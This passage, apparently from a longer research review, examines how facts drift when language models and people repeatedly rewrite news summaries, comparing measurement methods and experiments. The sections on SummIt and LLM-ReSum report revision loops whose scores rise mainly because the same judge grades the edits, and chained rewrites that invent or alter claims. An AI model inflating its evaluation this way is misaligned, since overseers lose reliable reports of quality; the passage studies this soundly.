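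The stepwise check misses earlier errors because each new version copies them accurately. It also penalises repairs. If a fourth version put "may have" back into the lorry sentence, the words would look like an unsupported change to anyone who had only version 3. Stepwise comparison is still the way to find which revision introduced an error, but measuring the size of the drift requires comparison with the article.

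Both comparisons can use a similarity score instead of a list of claims. *ConvoDrift* (2026), a dataset of conversations in which a model's response changes in tone over several turns, uses embeddings to compare each response with the previous one and with the first. The last response had an average similarity of 0.852 to the first, which suggests that the meaning largely survived. But similarity is a poor guide to individual facts. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains, the final texts kept only 34% of the news article's 26 marked items but still had a similarity of about 0.78 to the article.

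The choice of score can matter more than the choice of comparison. Acharjee, Aich and colleagues (2025), in *Who Remembers What?*, collected 700 chains of summaries by people, language models or both, starting from paragraphs of news, medical abstracts, legal summaries and other texts. Two of their measures are:

stepwise change = average of (1 − BERTScore between a version and the one before it)

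unsupported content = average of (1 − probability that the source entails the version)

Of the five systems tested, Mistral-Saba had the lowest stepwise change, at 0.11, and Compound Beta the highest, at 0.21. But Compound Beta had the least unsupported content, at 0.18, compared with 0.30 for Mistral-Saba. This reversal comes from switching from BERTScore to entailment, rather than from switching from stepwise to cumulative comparison. The paper also gives BERTScores against the source, and these put the five systems and the human writers in exactly the same order as the stepwise scores. Compound Beta seems to have reworded heavily, which isn't drift in itself, while adding little.

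A third measure in the same paper has a fault that counting claims avoids. It adds up −p × log p for all the facts in the source, where p is the probability that a version preserves the fact, and a low total is meant to be good. But the expression is zero both when p is 0 and when p is 1, so a chain that had certainly lost every fact would score as well as one that had certainly kept them all.

### Separating rewriting from shortening

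Most revisions shorten a text, and a shorter summary has to leave more out. Suppose a series of rewrites reduces the Harwick article to a 25-word phone alert that states two of the eight claims correctly. Six claims have gone, but even a careful writer with the article at hand couldn't fit all eight into 25 words. To find out how many would have gone anyway, the same model can write a 25-word summary straight from the article. This is a direct-summary control, and it gives a simple subtraction:

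effect of rewriting = retention of the direct summary − retention of the rewritten version

If the direct summary includes three of the eight claims and the last version in the chain includes two, the effect of repeated rewriting is 3/8 − 2/8, or 1/8. Five of the six lost claims are then due to length, and one is due to repeated rewriting. A real test needs many chains and many direct summaries, because a model's output varies between attempts.

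Without a control, researchers can overestimate how much of the loss rewriting causes. Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains lost about two-thirds of the marked items, but the texts had also shrunk to about 50 words, a quarter of the article's length. A 50-word summary written directly from the article would also have omitted many of the items, and the experiment had no such summaries for comparison.

### Sixteen medical abstracts, cut to 64 characters

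The control comes from an experiment with human writers. In *Message Distortion in Information Cascades*, Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West (2019) tried to separate the telephone effect, distortion from passing a message along, from the summary effect, distortion from shortening it. They chose 16 abstracts from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, four each on vaccination, breast cancer, cardiovascular disease and nutrition.

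Each abstract was about 2,000 characters long. Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, cut it to about 1,000 characters. Other workers cut those summaries to 500, and so on to 250, 125 and finally 64, roughly the length of a headline. Every abstract had eight of these chains. In the control group, workers always shortened the original abstract, and they wrote eight summaries of it at each length. The two groups together produced 256 summaries at each length, or 1,280 in total.

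The researchers disabled copying and pasting. They also didn't let anyone summarise the same abstract twice at one step, so one careless worker couldn't spoil several chains. A simpler design would have kept the length constant and measured only the effect of retelling, but workers could then have reproduced the text they received.

The researchers listed the main facts of each abstract under the headings participants, intervention, outcomes and conclusion. For each summary, they then gave every fact one of four labels. The last column shows how the labels would apply to claim 3 of the Harwick article.

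| Label | Meaning | Example for claim 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A | The summary captures the whole fact, apart from insignificant details | "Engineers found cracks in two of the eight supports." |
| B | It captures the essence but omits significant detail | "Engineers found cracks in the bridge." |
| C | It doesn't capture the fact, or not sufficiently | "The bridge will close." |
| D | It contradicts the original | "Engineers found no cracks." |

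Three workers labelled each fact, and they saw summaries of different lengths together so that they would apply the labels consistently. The researchers then reviewed all the labels, paying most attention to the 33% of cases in which the three workers hadn't all agreed. Some labels were hard to choose. For example, if a study had 1,067 participants and a summary says "a thousand", the fact could be labelled either partly preserved or contradicted.

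Labels A and B correspond roughly to "kept" in the Harwick table, C to "dropped" and D to "altered". No label covers added claims, so the results would not show whether a worker had invented a detail that contradicted none of the listed facts. The experiment therefore measures retention much better than precision.

### The conclusion suffered most

The chains preserved fewer facts in full than the control summaries did, and conclusions fared worst. According to the paper's introduction, chain summaries stated the conclusion correctly about 25 percentage points less often than control summaries. The results section gives only a lower bound for the gap in A labels, more than 15 points. The chain and control summaries were the same length, so shortening alone can't explain the difference.

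One chain of summaries began with a study of coffee and mortality. Coffee drinkers had a higher risk of death, but their risk was lower than that of non-drinkers once the researchers accounted for smoking and other factors. This reversal became harder to follow as the summaries got shorter, and the last summary contradicted the study.

The facts that remained were also less important. At 64 characters, conclusions made up 13% of the A-labelled facts in the control group and 4% in the chains. Facts about the participants, such as their age or number, made up 14% in the control group and 29% in the chains. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compare this to tunnel vision. In news, an example would be a phone alert that gives the 6–3 vote but not the reason for closing the bridge.

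They also tracked key phrases, such as "mortality". The longer a phrase had lasted in a chain, the more likely it was to survive the next step, whereas a fact's chance of survival fell from step to step. Counting surviving keywords could therefore make a text look stable while its meaning was still getting worse.

### When a good intermediate summary helps

At each step, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues picked out the summary a worker had made from the best of the eight previous texts, the one with the most A-labelled facts. These summaries preserved most kinds of fact at least as well as the control summaries did. The exceptions were the conclusion and the basic description of what the study had tested. Summaries made from the worst previous text showed that one careless worker could do a lot of damage.

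The researchers suggest this is because a clear 500-character text by another layperson is easier to summarise than 2,000 characters of medical jargon. The workers' scores on a medical quiz are consistent with this. Among people who summarised the original abstracts, high scorers lost significantly fewer facts than low scorers, but in the chains the difference wasn't significant. Knowledge may also have stopped helping there because earlier workers had already introduced errors.

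Keeping the authors' own terms helped too. The researchers paired chain summaries that had preserved the facts about equally well but used different numbers of the original key phrases. In the later steps, the summary with more of those phrases lost less when the next worker shortened it, but in the first steps there was little difference.

Before an editor can use the good intermediate summary, someone has to identify it. The researchers did so by checking all eight summaries against the facts in the original abstract. Only one summary per abstract and length qualified, so each comparison at a given length is based on 16 texts. The benefit did not extend to the conclusion, the part readers most need.

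Language models offer a partial parallel when they summarise very long texts, often by summarising each section and then merging the results. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, note that merging can amplify invented details. In their tests with Llama 3.1 models on legal and narrative texts, adding material from the source at the merging stage gave better results than either plain merging or summarising the whole text directly. Intermediate summaries can therefore help a model too, at least when it can also consult the source.

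### The missing test with language models

The 2019 results are a baseline for how people summarise medical texts, and Horta Ribeiro and colleagues warn that results may differ for news. One reason to expect a difference is that abstracts usually end with their conclusion, while news articles usually start with their main point. A language model also has less trouble than a layperson with medical vocabulary, so it may gain less from someone else's simpler version.

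No one appears to have repeated the full experiment with language models. Two of the original researchers returned to the task in 2023 to see how many crowd workers would use a language model for it. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) had workers do a single step, summarising the same medical abstracts in about 100 words, and estimated that 33% to 46% of the 46 summaries came from a language model. Anyone who wants a new human baseline now has to make sure that people write it. For a follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote 1,440 summaries of the abstracts, but again without a chain.

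Acharjee and colleagues made the closest comparison of people and models over several steps. In their five-step chains, the measure of unsupported content was 0.54 for people and between 0.18 and 0.34 for the five systems. They had no separate control group, but every writer had to produce 50 to 60 words. The first summary in each chain, written directly from the source, was therefore about the same length as the last, and comparing the two would have shown the effect of rewriting. The published scores don't allow this comparison because they are averaged over whole chains.

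Some chains were mixed, with a model revising a person's summary or a person revising a model's. These scored 0.20 and 0.18, better than people alone or the same model alone (0.27). But the mixed chains had two steps instead of five, so their lower scores may just reflect fewer rewrites.

*What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) comes closer to a matched control in an experiment on the memory of AI agents. An agent read a long document containing twelve facts and had to condense its notes periodically. One version of the agent replaced its notes with a new summary each time and lost about half the facts. Another could retrieve material from the original and recalled about 95% of them. Both used the same amount of memory on average, so shortening alone doesn't explain the gap. But the second agent could look up a fact after receiving the question, whereas the writer of a direct summary has to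 decide in advance what to include. The experiment therefore measures the effect of losing access to the source, which is probably larger than the effect of rewriting alone.

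## Revising with the article in view

A model that has both the article and its earlier summary can recheck each claim before revising. Its edits can correct wrong claims, but they can also spoil or delete correct ones. An editor judging a revision method needs to know how often each happens. Most studies report only an average score for the whole summary, which does not separate the two.

### The critique-and-revise loop

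Most methods for making a summary more faithful follow the same steps. Applied to the six-claim Harwick summary, which states as fact that a lorry struck the bridge, they would go like this:

1. The model drafts the summary from the article.
2. A checker, which may be the same model, compares the draft with the article and picks out the sentence about the lorry.
3. The checker writes feedback, such as "The police said only that a lorry may have struck the bridge."
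4. The model receives the article, the draft and the feedback, and restores "may have".
5. The checker goes through the whole new version, because the edit may have changed something else.
6. The loop stops when the checker finds no more errors, or after a set number of rounds.

If the checker misses the lost hedge at step 2, the loop ends at once and the error stays. If it wrongly flags the sentence about the cracks, the model will edit a correct claim. Deleting the lorry sentence would also pass the check, but the summary would no longer include the police's remark.

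*SummIt* (Zhang, Liu and Zhang, 2023) built an early version of the loop from two copies of GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. One copy wrote the summaries and the other evaluated them. To prevent free rewriting, the evaluator had to choose from five kinds of instruction: add some information, remove some, rephrase some, shorten the summary, or leave it alone. It evaluated general quality as well as accuracy, so it could ask for a faithful summary to be shortened.

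A later paper, *Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback* (Wadhwa, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), split the work of improving factual consistency into three steps, called Detect, Critique, Refine. A separate model detected bad summaries, a language model described the specific errors, and the summary was then edited based on that description. The critic only had to explain the errors, because another model had already decided that there were some. The method consistently did better than existing methods that handled refinement as a single task.

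### When the loop marks its own work

Zhang and colleagues tested SummIt on 1,000 articles each from CNN/Daily Mail and XSum. Their main score was G-Eval, in which a language model, here the same evaluator used in SummIt's revision loop, grades a text from 1 to 5. They also collected human ratings and used two small automatic checkers, FactCC and DAE, that were not part of the loop. The table compares ChatGPT's single-pass summaries with SummIt's revised ones.

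| Summaries | Loop's own evaluator | Outside measures |
|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | 3.46 → 4.33 | People's overall rating: 4.01 → 4.09 |
| XSum | 3.47 → 4.24 | People's overall rating: 3.92 → 3.96; FactCC: 28.0 → 36.0; DAE: 10.3 → 33.0 |
| XSum, with a list of facts extracted from the article | 3.85 → 4.95 | FactCC: 51.7 → 47.2; DAE: 93.7 → 90.4 |

The gain in the evaluator's own scores was more than ten times as large as the gain in people's ratings. In the last row, the evaluator's score rose by more than a point, but the summaries scored lower for faithfulness than before on both outside checkers. The summaries that ChatGPT wrote in a single pass from the list of facts scored highest on those two checkers.

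The gain is inflated because the loop keeps editing until the summary passes the evaluator's check, so the evaluator's score tends to rise whether or not the summary improves. Errors that the evaluator can't detect survive every round without lowering the final score, and changing a sound claim that it wrongly flags raises the score.

Chance adds to this if the loop also keeps whichever version scores highest. Suppose rewording alone shifts a judge's score with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the loop picks the highest-scoring of four equally good versions. On average, the winner will score about 0.5 points above its real quality.

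LLM-ReSum, a loop by Nguyen and colleagues, has both problems. If its judge rates a summary below 4 out of 5 on any criterion, the system rewrites it, for up to three rounds. If no version passes, the system returns the one whose lowest rating is highest. The rewrite prompt even includes an instruction that the new summary must score at least 4 on every criterion.

The average accuracy rating for all summaries of CNN articles rose from 4.49 to 4.51, and for the Daily Mail it stayed at 4.52. The paper's headline gain in accuracy, "up to 33%", applies only to summaries with low initial scores. In that group, the rating rose from 3.20 to 4.25 for CNN and from 3.83 to 4.17 for the Daily Mail. Some of those summaries probably got low ratings by chance and would have scored higher if rated again without edits. The ratings also appear to come from the same judge used in the loop, and Nguyen and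 colleagues acknowledge the risk of favouritism.

People compared the first and revised summaries of about 90 news, scientific and patent documents. They preferred the revised version for coverage in 97% of cases, for accuracy in 62% and for clarity in 46%, so the clearest benefit was the addition of missing content. Nguyen and colleagues describe the documents as a random sample, but it must have consisted mainly of documents whose summaries had changed. The average ratings suggest that the revision loop left most summaries unchanged, and readers couldn't have preferred a revision identical to the first version.

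### Errors fixed and errors made

In *Multi-round, Chain-of-thought Post-editing for Unfaithful Summaries*, Lee, Li and Ouyang (2025) used one model as both critic and editor, in separate sessions. The critic rated each summary's faithfulness from 1 to 5, and the editor revised any summary rated below 5, for up to five rounds. To avoid self-scoring, they measured the results with QAFactEval, DAE and FactCC, none of which guided the edits. They used summaries from older systems because those summaries already had human labels for their errors.

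The outside scores differ in how much improvement they show from editing. On the FRANK summaries, Llama 3.3 70B raised the QAFactEval score by half, from 2.43 to 3.64, but raised DAE only from 0.795 to 0.803 and FactCC from 0.374 to 0.392. Google's older text-bison reached a slightly lower QAFactEval score, 3.56, but much higher DAE and FactCC scores, 0.906 and 0.516. Lee and colleagues also report an "editing success rate" of 98.6% for Llama, which is the share of faulty summaries it changed at all, whether or not the change corrected the error.

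They don't count damaged claims either, but there are signs of unnecessary editing. Llama's balanced accuracy as a critic was about 75%, so it would probably send some sound summaries to the editor. A second dataset, DeFacto, includes corrections written by people. The faulty originals had a ROUGE-1 overlap of 0.76 with those corrections, while Llama's edited versions had an overlap of 0.71. The people evidently changed less of the wording than the model did. Extra rewording isn't necessarily wrong, but each changed phrase gives the model another chance to alter a correct claim.

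The editor also didn't need to locate an error precisely. In tests with Mixtral 8x7B on XSum summaries, the passages the model named as faulty overlapped poorly with those people had marked. Yet giving it the human-marked passages instead barely raised the QAFactEval score, from 2.71 to 2.75. Lee and colleagues conclude that reasoning about where the error lies matters more than finding the exact words. Another possible explanation is that the model rewrites most of a one-sentence summary wherever the error is.

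The evidence a model uses affects how well it revises a summary. In *Correcting Hallucinations in News Summaries*, Vladika, Soydemir and Matthes (2025) had GPT-4o-mini revise 819 news summaries from SummEdits by writing questions about each summary, answering them, and using the answers to rewrite it. The answers came from the model's own memory, one of three search engines, or the original article. When they came from the article, the revised summaries had an average estimated probability of 18% or 19%, depending on the prompt, of contradicting the reference summary. With the other sources, it was 30% to 42%.

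The study doesn't give scores for the summaries before revision, so the averages can't show whether revising helped overall. Its examples show how a correction can go wrong, though the evidence in them came from search engines. One faulty summary described an "old" image from the James Webb Space Telescope that helped "biologists", where the reference had "new" and "astronomers". Using Google results, a method called CoVe replaced the summary with an explanation that the telescope isn't designed for biology and is "capable of capturing" images of a galaxy cluster. This corrected the mistake about biologists but lost the news that the telescope had taken a new picture.

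In another case, CoVe's revision included the arrest of the head of the media company Ozy, then added that there was no information about the arrest. The other method, RARR, kept the original sentence and replaced the faulty words. Vladika and colleagues attribute the difference to RARR's prompt, which includes six worked examples, while CoVe's has none.

Xie and Ni come closest to separating repairs from damage, because they report results for sound and faulty summaries separately. They ran their system for up to three rounds on 43 sound and 57 faulty summaries from SummEdits, prompting the model to change only the flagged words when rewriting. The system left all 43 sound summaries unchanged. Among the faulty ones, the average entailment score rose only from 21 to 25 out of 100, and the contradiction score fell from 72 to 69.

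The sound summaries averaged 84 for entailment and 2 for contradiction, so fully repairing a faulty summary should raise its entailment score by about 63 points and lower its contradiction score by about 70. The reported gains, averaged over 57 summaries, are roughly what two to four complete repairs would produce. The system did no damage, but it made very few edits. It made none when Llama 3.3 70B replaced Qwen-Plus as the model that extracts claims and rewrites summaries.

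In Xie and Ni's main comparison, their revised summaries got a factuality rating of 82, compared with 60 for RARR using Bing. But the 60 comes from Vladika and colleagues' paper, which used a different sample, and Xie and Ni's summaries already scored 81 before revision. The same model made the edits and gave the ratings.

People's ratings of factual reliability rose more, from 3.72 to 4.08 out of 5 over 50 summaries. At least five summaries must have improved to produce that rise, even if each went from the lowest possible rating to the highest, and more must have improved if the gains were smaller. That is hard to reconcile with a system that leaves nearly everything unchanged.

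### Training a model on its own critiques

Revision takes extra computation for every summary. In *Learning from Self Critique and Refinement for Faithful LLM Summarization*, Hu, Koppula and colleagues (2025) instead used a model's own critiques to train it to write a more faithful summary the first time. They tested this method, SCRPO, on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

For each of 10,000 training articles, the model writes several one-sentence summaries. It splits each summary into single facts, checks every fact against the article, and revises the summary using a list of the unsupported facts. The method then takes the draft with the smallest share of unsupported facts and uses its revised version as the preferred text. The rejected text is the draft with the largest share, left unrevised. Training makes the model more likely to write texts like the preferred one and less likely to write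 texts like the rejected one.

The table gives MiniCheck scores for the original model, the same model revising its summaries at run time, and the trained model writing in a single pass. The critiques did not use MiniCheck.

| Method | XSum | CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no revision | 0.701 | 0.715 |
| Critique and revision at run time | 0.722 | 0.746 |
| SCRPO training, no revision | 0.761 | 0.806 |

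On both collections, training improved the score nearly three times as much as revision did. Hu and colleagues suggest that training combines what the model can work out from thousands of articles, whereas revision handles each article separately. Part of the gain came from comparing drafts rather than editing them. A model trained only on pairs of unrevised drafts, ranked by its own critiques, scored 0.738 on XSum and 0.752 on CNN/Daily Mail, still better than revising at run time.

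In one example, revision replaced one error with another. A report on New Zealand's 2005 election gave Labour 50 seats and the National Party 49 in a parliament of 122. The original model's summary called this a Labour victory, one seat short of a majority. After critique and revision, the summary dropped that claim but called the result "a tie". The trained model's summary gave both seat counts correctly and made neither error.

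In another example, a candidate to lead the Organization of American States claimed to have 17 of the 18 votes needed to win. The original summary changed this to support from "17 out of 18 member states", although the organisation had 34 members. The revision kept the mistake, but the trained model got it right.

Six people compared summaries from the original and trained models for 80 XSum articles. They judged the trained model's summary more faithful in 24% of comparisons and less faithful in 1%. The other 75% were ties, including cases where both summaries contained errors. This comparison didn't include the summaries revised at run time. Those have only average scores from automatic metrics, with no count of the claims that revision fixed or damaged.

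A higher faithfulness score can come with a loss of content. When Hu and colleagues paired each draft with its own revision, instead of choosing the extremes, the MiniCheck score on XSum rose to 0.828, but the relevance rating fell from 4.18 to 3.97 out of 5. The method also seems to need a model that can detect its own errors. Versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters became considerably less faithful after training.

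### Revising for length, density or style

Many revisions are made for reasons other than accuracy, but they can still change a correct claim. One of SummIt's summaries reported that two hospitals in Swansea and Bridgend had already cancelled some operations. After the evaluator's feedback called for a shorter text, the next version lost this detail and said only that "some surgical procedures" had been cancelled. It also slightly altered another claim. The earlier version said that hospitals might have to choose between emergency care and non-urgent surgery, while the new one said that they might have to put emergency care first.

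Chain of Density, a prompting method that Adams and colleagues published in 2023, adds detail to a summary without making it longer. GPT-4 writes a sparse summary, then rewrites it four times at the same length, each time adding one to three names or other details from the article. To make room, it has to merge and compress the existing text. In the Harwick summary, it could fit in the 6–3 vote by cutting "may have", or by combining the cracks and the lorry in one clause that suggests a connection. Adams and colleagues mainly studied how dense a summary readers prefer, which doesn't show how many claims remain intact after each rewrite.

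Requests about style carry a similar risk. In tests by Belem and colleagues, even plain paraphrasing often changed how certain a finding sounded, so a model asked to make a summary livelier could easily remove a hedge.

In *Exploring Iterative Controllable Summarization with Large Language Models*, Ryu, Do and colleagues (2024) studied revision towards numerical targets. They asked models to summarise news articles at a set length, such as 20% of the article, or with a set share of words copied from it, such as 90%. If a summary missed its target by more than five percentage points, the model tried again, for up to 20 rounds.

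Simply asking again rarely worked. GPT-4o never met the length target in about 70% of cases, and all its successes came on the first attempt. Ryu and colleagues then had the model measure its previous summary step by step, explain why the summary had missed the target, and rewrite it. With this guidance, GPT-4o met every length target in an average of 1.4 rounds.

Summaries produced by simply asking again had an automatic rating of 0.80 for consistency with the article. With the full guidance, the rating was 0.84 for revisions of length and 0.87 for revisions of the share of copied words. Copied words are more likely to match the article, which may explain the higher figure. There are no ratings for the first drafts, so these results don't show whether the revisions made the summaries more or less faithful.

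The models had more trouble meeting several targets at once. After a model corrected the length, changing the share of copied words could make the length wrong again. A later request that concerns only length or style could likewise make the summary less faithful, so the check against the article should come after the last edit.

### Past the third round

More rounds of revision don't necessarily improve a summary. Reviewers found that about 90% of SummIt's edits followed the evaluator's feedback. But from the second round on, they considered only about 50% to 60% of the edits beneficial, and that share fell as the rounds continued. The evaluator still generated change requests, a pattern Zhang and colleagues call over-correction. Their figures don't separate harmful edits from merely unnecessary ones, so the share of harmful edits in those rounds could be anywhere from zero to about half.

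Lee and colleagues found more benefit from repetition. Many summaries still improved in later rounds, and most passed the critic's check by the fourth. It took this long partly because their most detailed prompt told the editor to name only one faulty passage at a time, so a summary with three errors could need three rounds. Their rounds also had a narrower purpose than SummIt's, since the critic checked only faithfulness, not length or smoothness.

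A longer experiment on other tasks also suggests that the instruction matters. In *Another Turn, Better Output?*, Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025) had four models revise their answers over 12 turns, with 50 problems each for idea generation, coding and mathematics. In coding, the stronger models did best on the first turn, when Claude Sonnet 4 passed the tests up to 90% of the time. Pass rates then often fell to nearly zero by the fourth turn. In mathematics, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 7% to 41% over the 12 turns, and it did best when told to explain each step in more detail.

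After the first turn, though, the models received only their previous answer and an instruction such as "Improve it", without the original problem. That may explain some of the failures in code, and it makes the experiment more like chained rewriting than revision with the article in view. The experiment included no summaries and didn't measure faithfulness to a source.

No published experiment appears to have measured faithfulness after each round while a current model revised its own news summary for more than three rounds with the article available throughout. LLM-ReSum and Xie and Ni's system stop at three rounds. Lee and colleagues allowed five, but the summaries came from older systems. Ryu and colleagues allowed 20, but used models from 2024 and gave consistency ratings only for the final versions. It is therefore unknown whether a current model would eventually stop changing a faithful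 summary or keep revising it until it introduced an error.

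## Rewriting a summary without going back to the article

In chained rewriting, a model receives only the previous version of a summary, so it can't check that version against the article. Researchers have tested such chains on news texts in several experiments. The experiments differ most in the model's task at each step, which was to pick out the important parts, change the style, or translate the text without losing anything.

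### Which facts lasted 100 steps

Ghafouri and Ferrara kept the most detailed record of what disappears. In their invented article, the city of Riverside plans to spend $4.7 million renovating three libraries. Every AI agent in the chains was a copy of Gemini 3.0 Flash, one of Google's faster and cheaper models, and was told to pass on the important parts of the message it received.

Of the 26 items marked in the article, an average of 8.8 remained after 100 steps. Most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps, and the count then stayed near nine. The table groups the items by how well they lasted.

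| Share left after 100 steps | Kinds of item | Steps until half were gone |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | Place (100%), organisation (50%), sum of money, quantities | More than 100 |
| 25% to 50% | Dates (35%), the council's vote (30%), people's names | 7 to 57 |
| Under 25% | Percentages, duration, quotations, opinions, hedges | 1 to 3 |

Another article might produce a different order, because five of these kinds contain only one item. The 100% for places just means that "Riverside" was still in the summary at the end of every chain.

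Hedges and opinions disappeared fastest. Half of them were gone after the first step, when the model still had the whole article, so repeated rewriting didn't cause those losses, though it made them hard to undo. Dates, people's names and the vote took between 7 and 57 steps to fall by half, which makes them better evidence of damage from repeated rewriting.

If the Harwick article followed the same pattern, a late message would probably still contain the town's name and the £4.1 million. Most chains would have lost the 6–3 vote by then, and the first message would often omit the police's "may have".

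After step 100, the model received one more instruction, to share the information with a human reader. The average count rose only from 8.7 to 8.8. The model had no source from which to restore the missing facts.

### A 40% overrun moves to another project

Ghafouri and Ferrara describe the loss as compression without substitution, meaning the model deletes information instead of replacing it. Their evidence is that the messages got much shorter but stayed on the same topic. Neither length nor topic shows whether the remaining statements are correct, and a text from the end of one chain contains several that aren't.

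In this 67-word text, the renovation runs from January 2024 to September 2026, more than two and a half years. The article describes a two-year project and gives no year for the January start. In the article, a councillor, Robert Tran, warns that a 2019 parks project went 40% over budget. In the later text, the libraries themselves face "potential budget overruns of up to 40%". The later text also leaves out Tran and turns his opinion that the timeline is unrealistic into "a high probability of schedule delays".

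The text has a precision of 7/10 when split into ten claims, with errors in the starting year, the likelihood of delays and the size of the overrun. Someone who only searched for "40%" would still count it as a surviving fact.

A social media post from the same set of experiments changed even more. In the original, the author is leaving a company after five years, has a last day of 15 March, and is moving to Seattle for a job at a tech company. In the final version, 15 March is the start date of the new job. The author is also looking for a home in one of three named areas, close to a light rail line, although the original doesn't mention housing. The chain of rewrites lengthened the post from 37 words to 60.

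These are individual texts that the researchers gave to human readers. They show that chains can add and alter claims, but not how often this happens. Ghafouri and Ferrara didn't count such errors across their 100 chains about the libraries.

### Certainty moves towards the middle

In a separate test, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten short texts about artificial sweeteners and body weight, ranging from very hedged ("remains speculative") to extremely confident ("mathematical fact"). Each text started 100 chains. The researchers scored the texts for assertiveness from 0 to 10. The originals scored between 2.4 and 7.2, but after 100 steps all ten groups averaged close to 4.4. The most hedged texts had gained up to 1.8 points, and the most confident had lost up to 2.6.

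A summary can be moderate in tone and still make inaccurate claims. One of the hedged originals suggests that people's preferences "might simply shift elsewhere", leaving the effect on weight uncertain. In the version that human readers received, "recent research" suggests that sweeteners may disappoint because people typically make up for the saved calories by eating more later in the day. The original mentions neither recent research nor later meals. The new text still contains "suggests", "may" and "inconclusive", so counting hedges wouldn't reveal that it presents speculation as a research finding.

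Belem and colleagues found a more one-sided change in shorter chains. Five models each paraphrased a sentence and then their own output, for five rounds in all. Most of the change in certainty came in the first round for research findings, but increases kept accumulating for sentences from radiology reports. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the radiology sentences more certain after one round and 40% after five, while decreases in certainty hardly grew for any model. The radiology sentences contained about three times as many markers of uncertainty per hundred words as the research findings, so the models had more hedges to lose. The researchers mention this as a possible reason but haven't shown that it is the cause.

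The two results are compatible. Several of the sweetener texts were far more confident than any normal report, so their certainty could drop a long way. Belem and colleagues also found that single rewrites of research findings shifted certainty in both directions, but unevenly. Four of the five models raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the least certain findings and lowered the certainty of 20% to 50% of the most certain ones. In breaking news, claims about causes and blame often start out hedged, like the police's remark about the lorry, so a chain of rewrites is more likely to strengthen them than to weaken them.

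### Opinions lose their owners

News reports also contain disagreements, and a reader needs to know who holds which view. Ghafouri and Ferrara used a text that set out three views on how organisations should handle personal data. It introduced them with phrases such as "one perspective emphasizes" and stated that every approach had drawbacks. The researchers counted a view as present if at least two of its keywords appeared. After 100 steps, an average of 0.91 of the three views remained, and only 59% of the final messages still acknowledged a trade-off.

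The version shown to readers is a numbered list of things to balance, such as "Utility vs. Security". It covers the same subject but doesn't show anyone disagreeing. Similarly, the majority and minority views in a report on a divided council could become a list of "key considerations".

Some arguments also last longer than others. In another test, the starting text contained four arguments about either housing or controversial speakers at universities. Arguments that a judge model had rated as stronger kept 25% of their keywords on average, compared with 14% for the weaker ones. Arguments for and against lasted about equally well. When the starting text contained only one argument, the difference between stronger and weaker arguments mostly disappeared, which suggests that weaker arguments are cut to make room for stronger ones. The keyword counts don't show whether the surviving arguments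 were still accurate.

### What readers remembered and trusted

About 200 people took part in each reading test. Some read an original text, and the rest read a version from the end of a chain. For the library article, readers of the original answered an average of 3.24 out of four factual questions correctly, while readers of the later version answered 1.69 correctly.

Almost all of that gap comes from omissions. The later version left out the number of new jobs and the councillor who doubted the timeline, and only 2% and 1% of its readers answered the questions about them correctly. 78% and 88% answered correctly about the two facts it did contain, the cost and the level of public support. None of the questions were about the misplaced 40% or the invented year, so the test didn't measure whether readers believed the errors.

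Readers noticed that something was missing, rating the later version 2.86 out of 7 for having enough information, compared with 3.49 for the original. Their support for the library project did not differ significantly between the two versions.

With the sweetener texts, however, readers found the later versions more credible. The hedged original scored 3.78 out of 7, and the version with the invented research scored 4.42. The confident original scored 3.42 and its later version 4.31. This comparison favors the later versions because the researchers deliberately wrote the originals in an extreme style. One calls sweeteners "vague alternatives to sugar", and another calls their benefits "an irrefutable fact". Almost any plainly written text would seem more credible. A fairer test would compare the later versions with accurate summaries in an ordinary style.

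### BuzzFeed articles in changing styles

Real news articles also lose information when a model repeatedly changes their style. In one experiment, GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions and answers for each of 100 BuzzFeed articles. GPT-3.5 then rewrote every article over and over, following instructions such as "Strictly Factual" or "For Teenagers". After each rewrite, a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 answered the ten questions, and GPT-4 marked the answers. Accuracy declined gradually with successive rewrites.

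GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so the result is weak evidence of how fast a current model would lose facts. A wrong answer may mean that a rewrite dropped the fact or altered it, or that GPT-3.5 misread a correct text, and the method can't distinguish these cases. It also misses an invented detail unless the detail changes one of the ten answers. GPT-3.5 may have answered some questions from its training data, which would hide the loss of a fact.

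The different styles make the decline harder to interpret. A version for teenagers should be simpler, so some loss of detail is expected, but the same loss isn't justified in a "strictly factual" version. Comparing the accuracy of chains that each used only one style would show how much the styles contributed to the decline.

### A lorry becomes a bus

Mohamed and colleagues took 150 BBC news passages from 2024, each 100 to 200 words long, and had a model translate them from English into another language and back 100 times. They told the model to preserve all the original meaning, and scored each English version by its claim precision against the original passage. They did the same with book summaries and film scripts.

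Llama 3.1 8B lost little precision when the other language was French, German or Dutch, but much more when it was Thai. Mistral 7B did worse than Llama in every language. The paper summarises the speed of decline as an "average gradient", which for the news passages was −0.004 for Llama with French and −0.038 for Mistral with Thai. These numbers are useful for ranking the languages and models, but they can't be average losses per round over the whole chain, because a score that starts at 1 can't fall by 0.038 a hundred times.

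One example, from Llama's chain through Thai, begins with a lorry driver fined after stone slabs fell from the vehicle and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. By the second round, the damage is up to £50,000. By the tenth, a bus has received a $50,000 fine because a large rock fell from it. By the fiftieth, a rock has hit the bus, there has been an explosion, and the bus receives $50,000 in compensation. In the last version, a small car receives the compensation.

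The number 50,000 appears in every version, but it changes from the value of a car to a fine and then to compensation, and the currency changes too. The vehicle that caused the accident also becomes the victim. Each version still reads as a possible, if odd, news item.

When each round included both French and Thai, and Llama or Mistral was chosen at random for each translation, precision fell to 0.063 after ten rounds and 0.04 after 100. With German and Chinese added to each round, it was 0.054 after ten. But these rounds contain three and five translations respectively, so ten rounds amount to 30 or 50 translations, and few news stories are translated nearly that many times.

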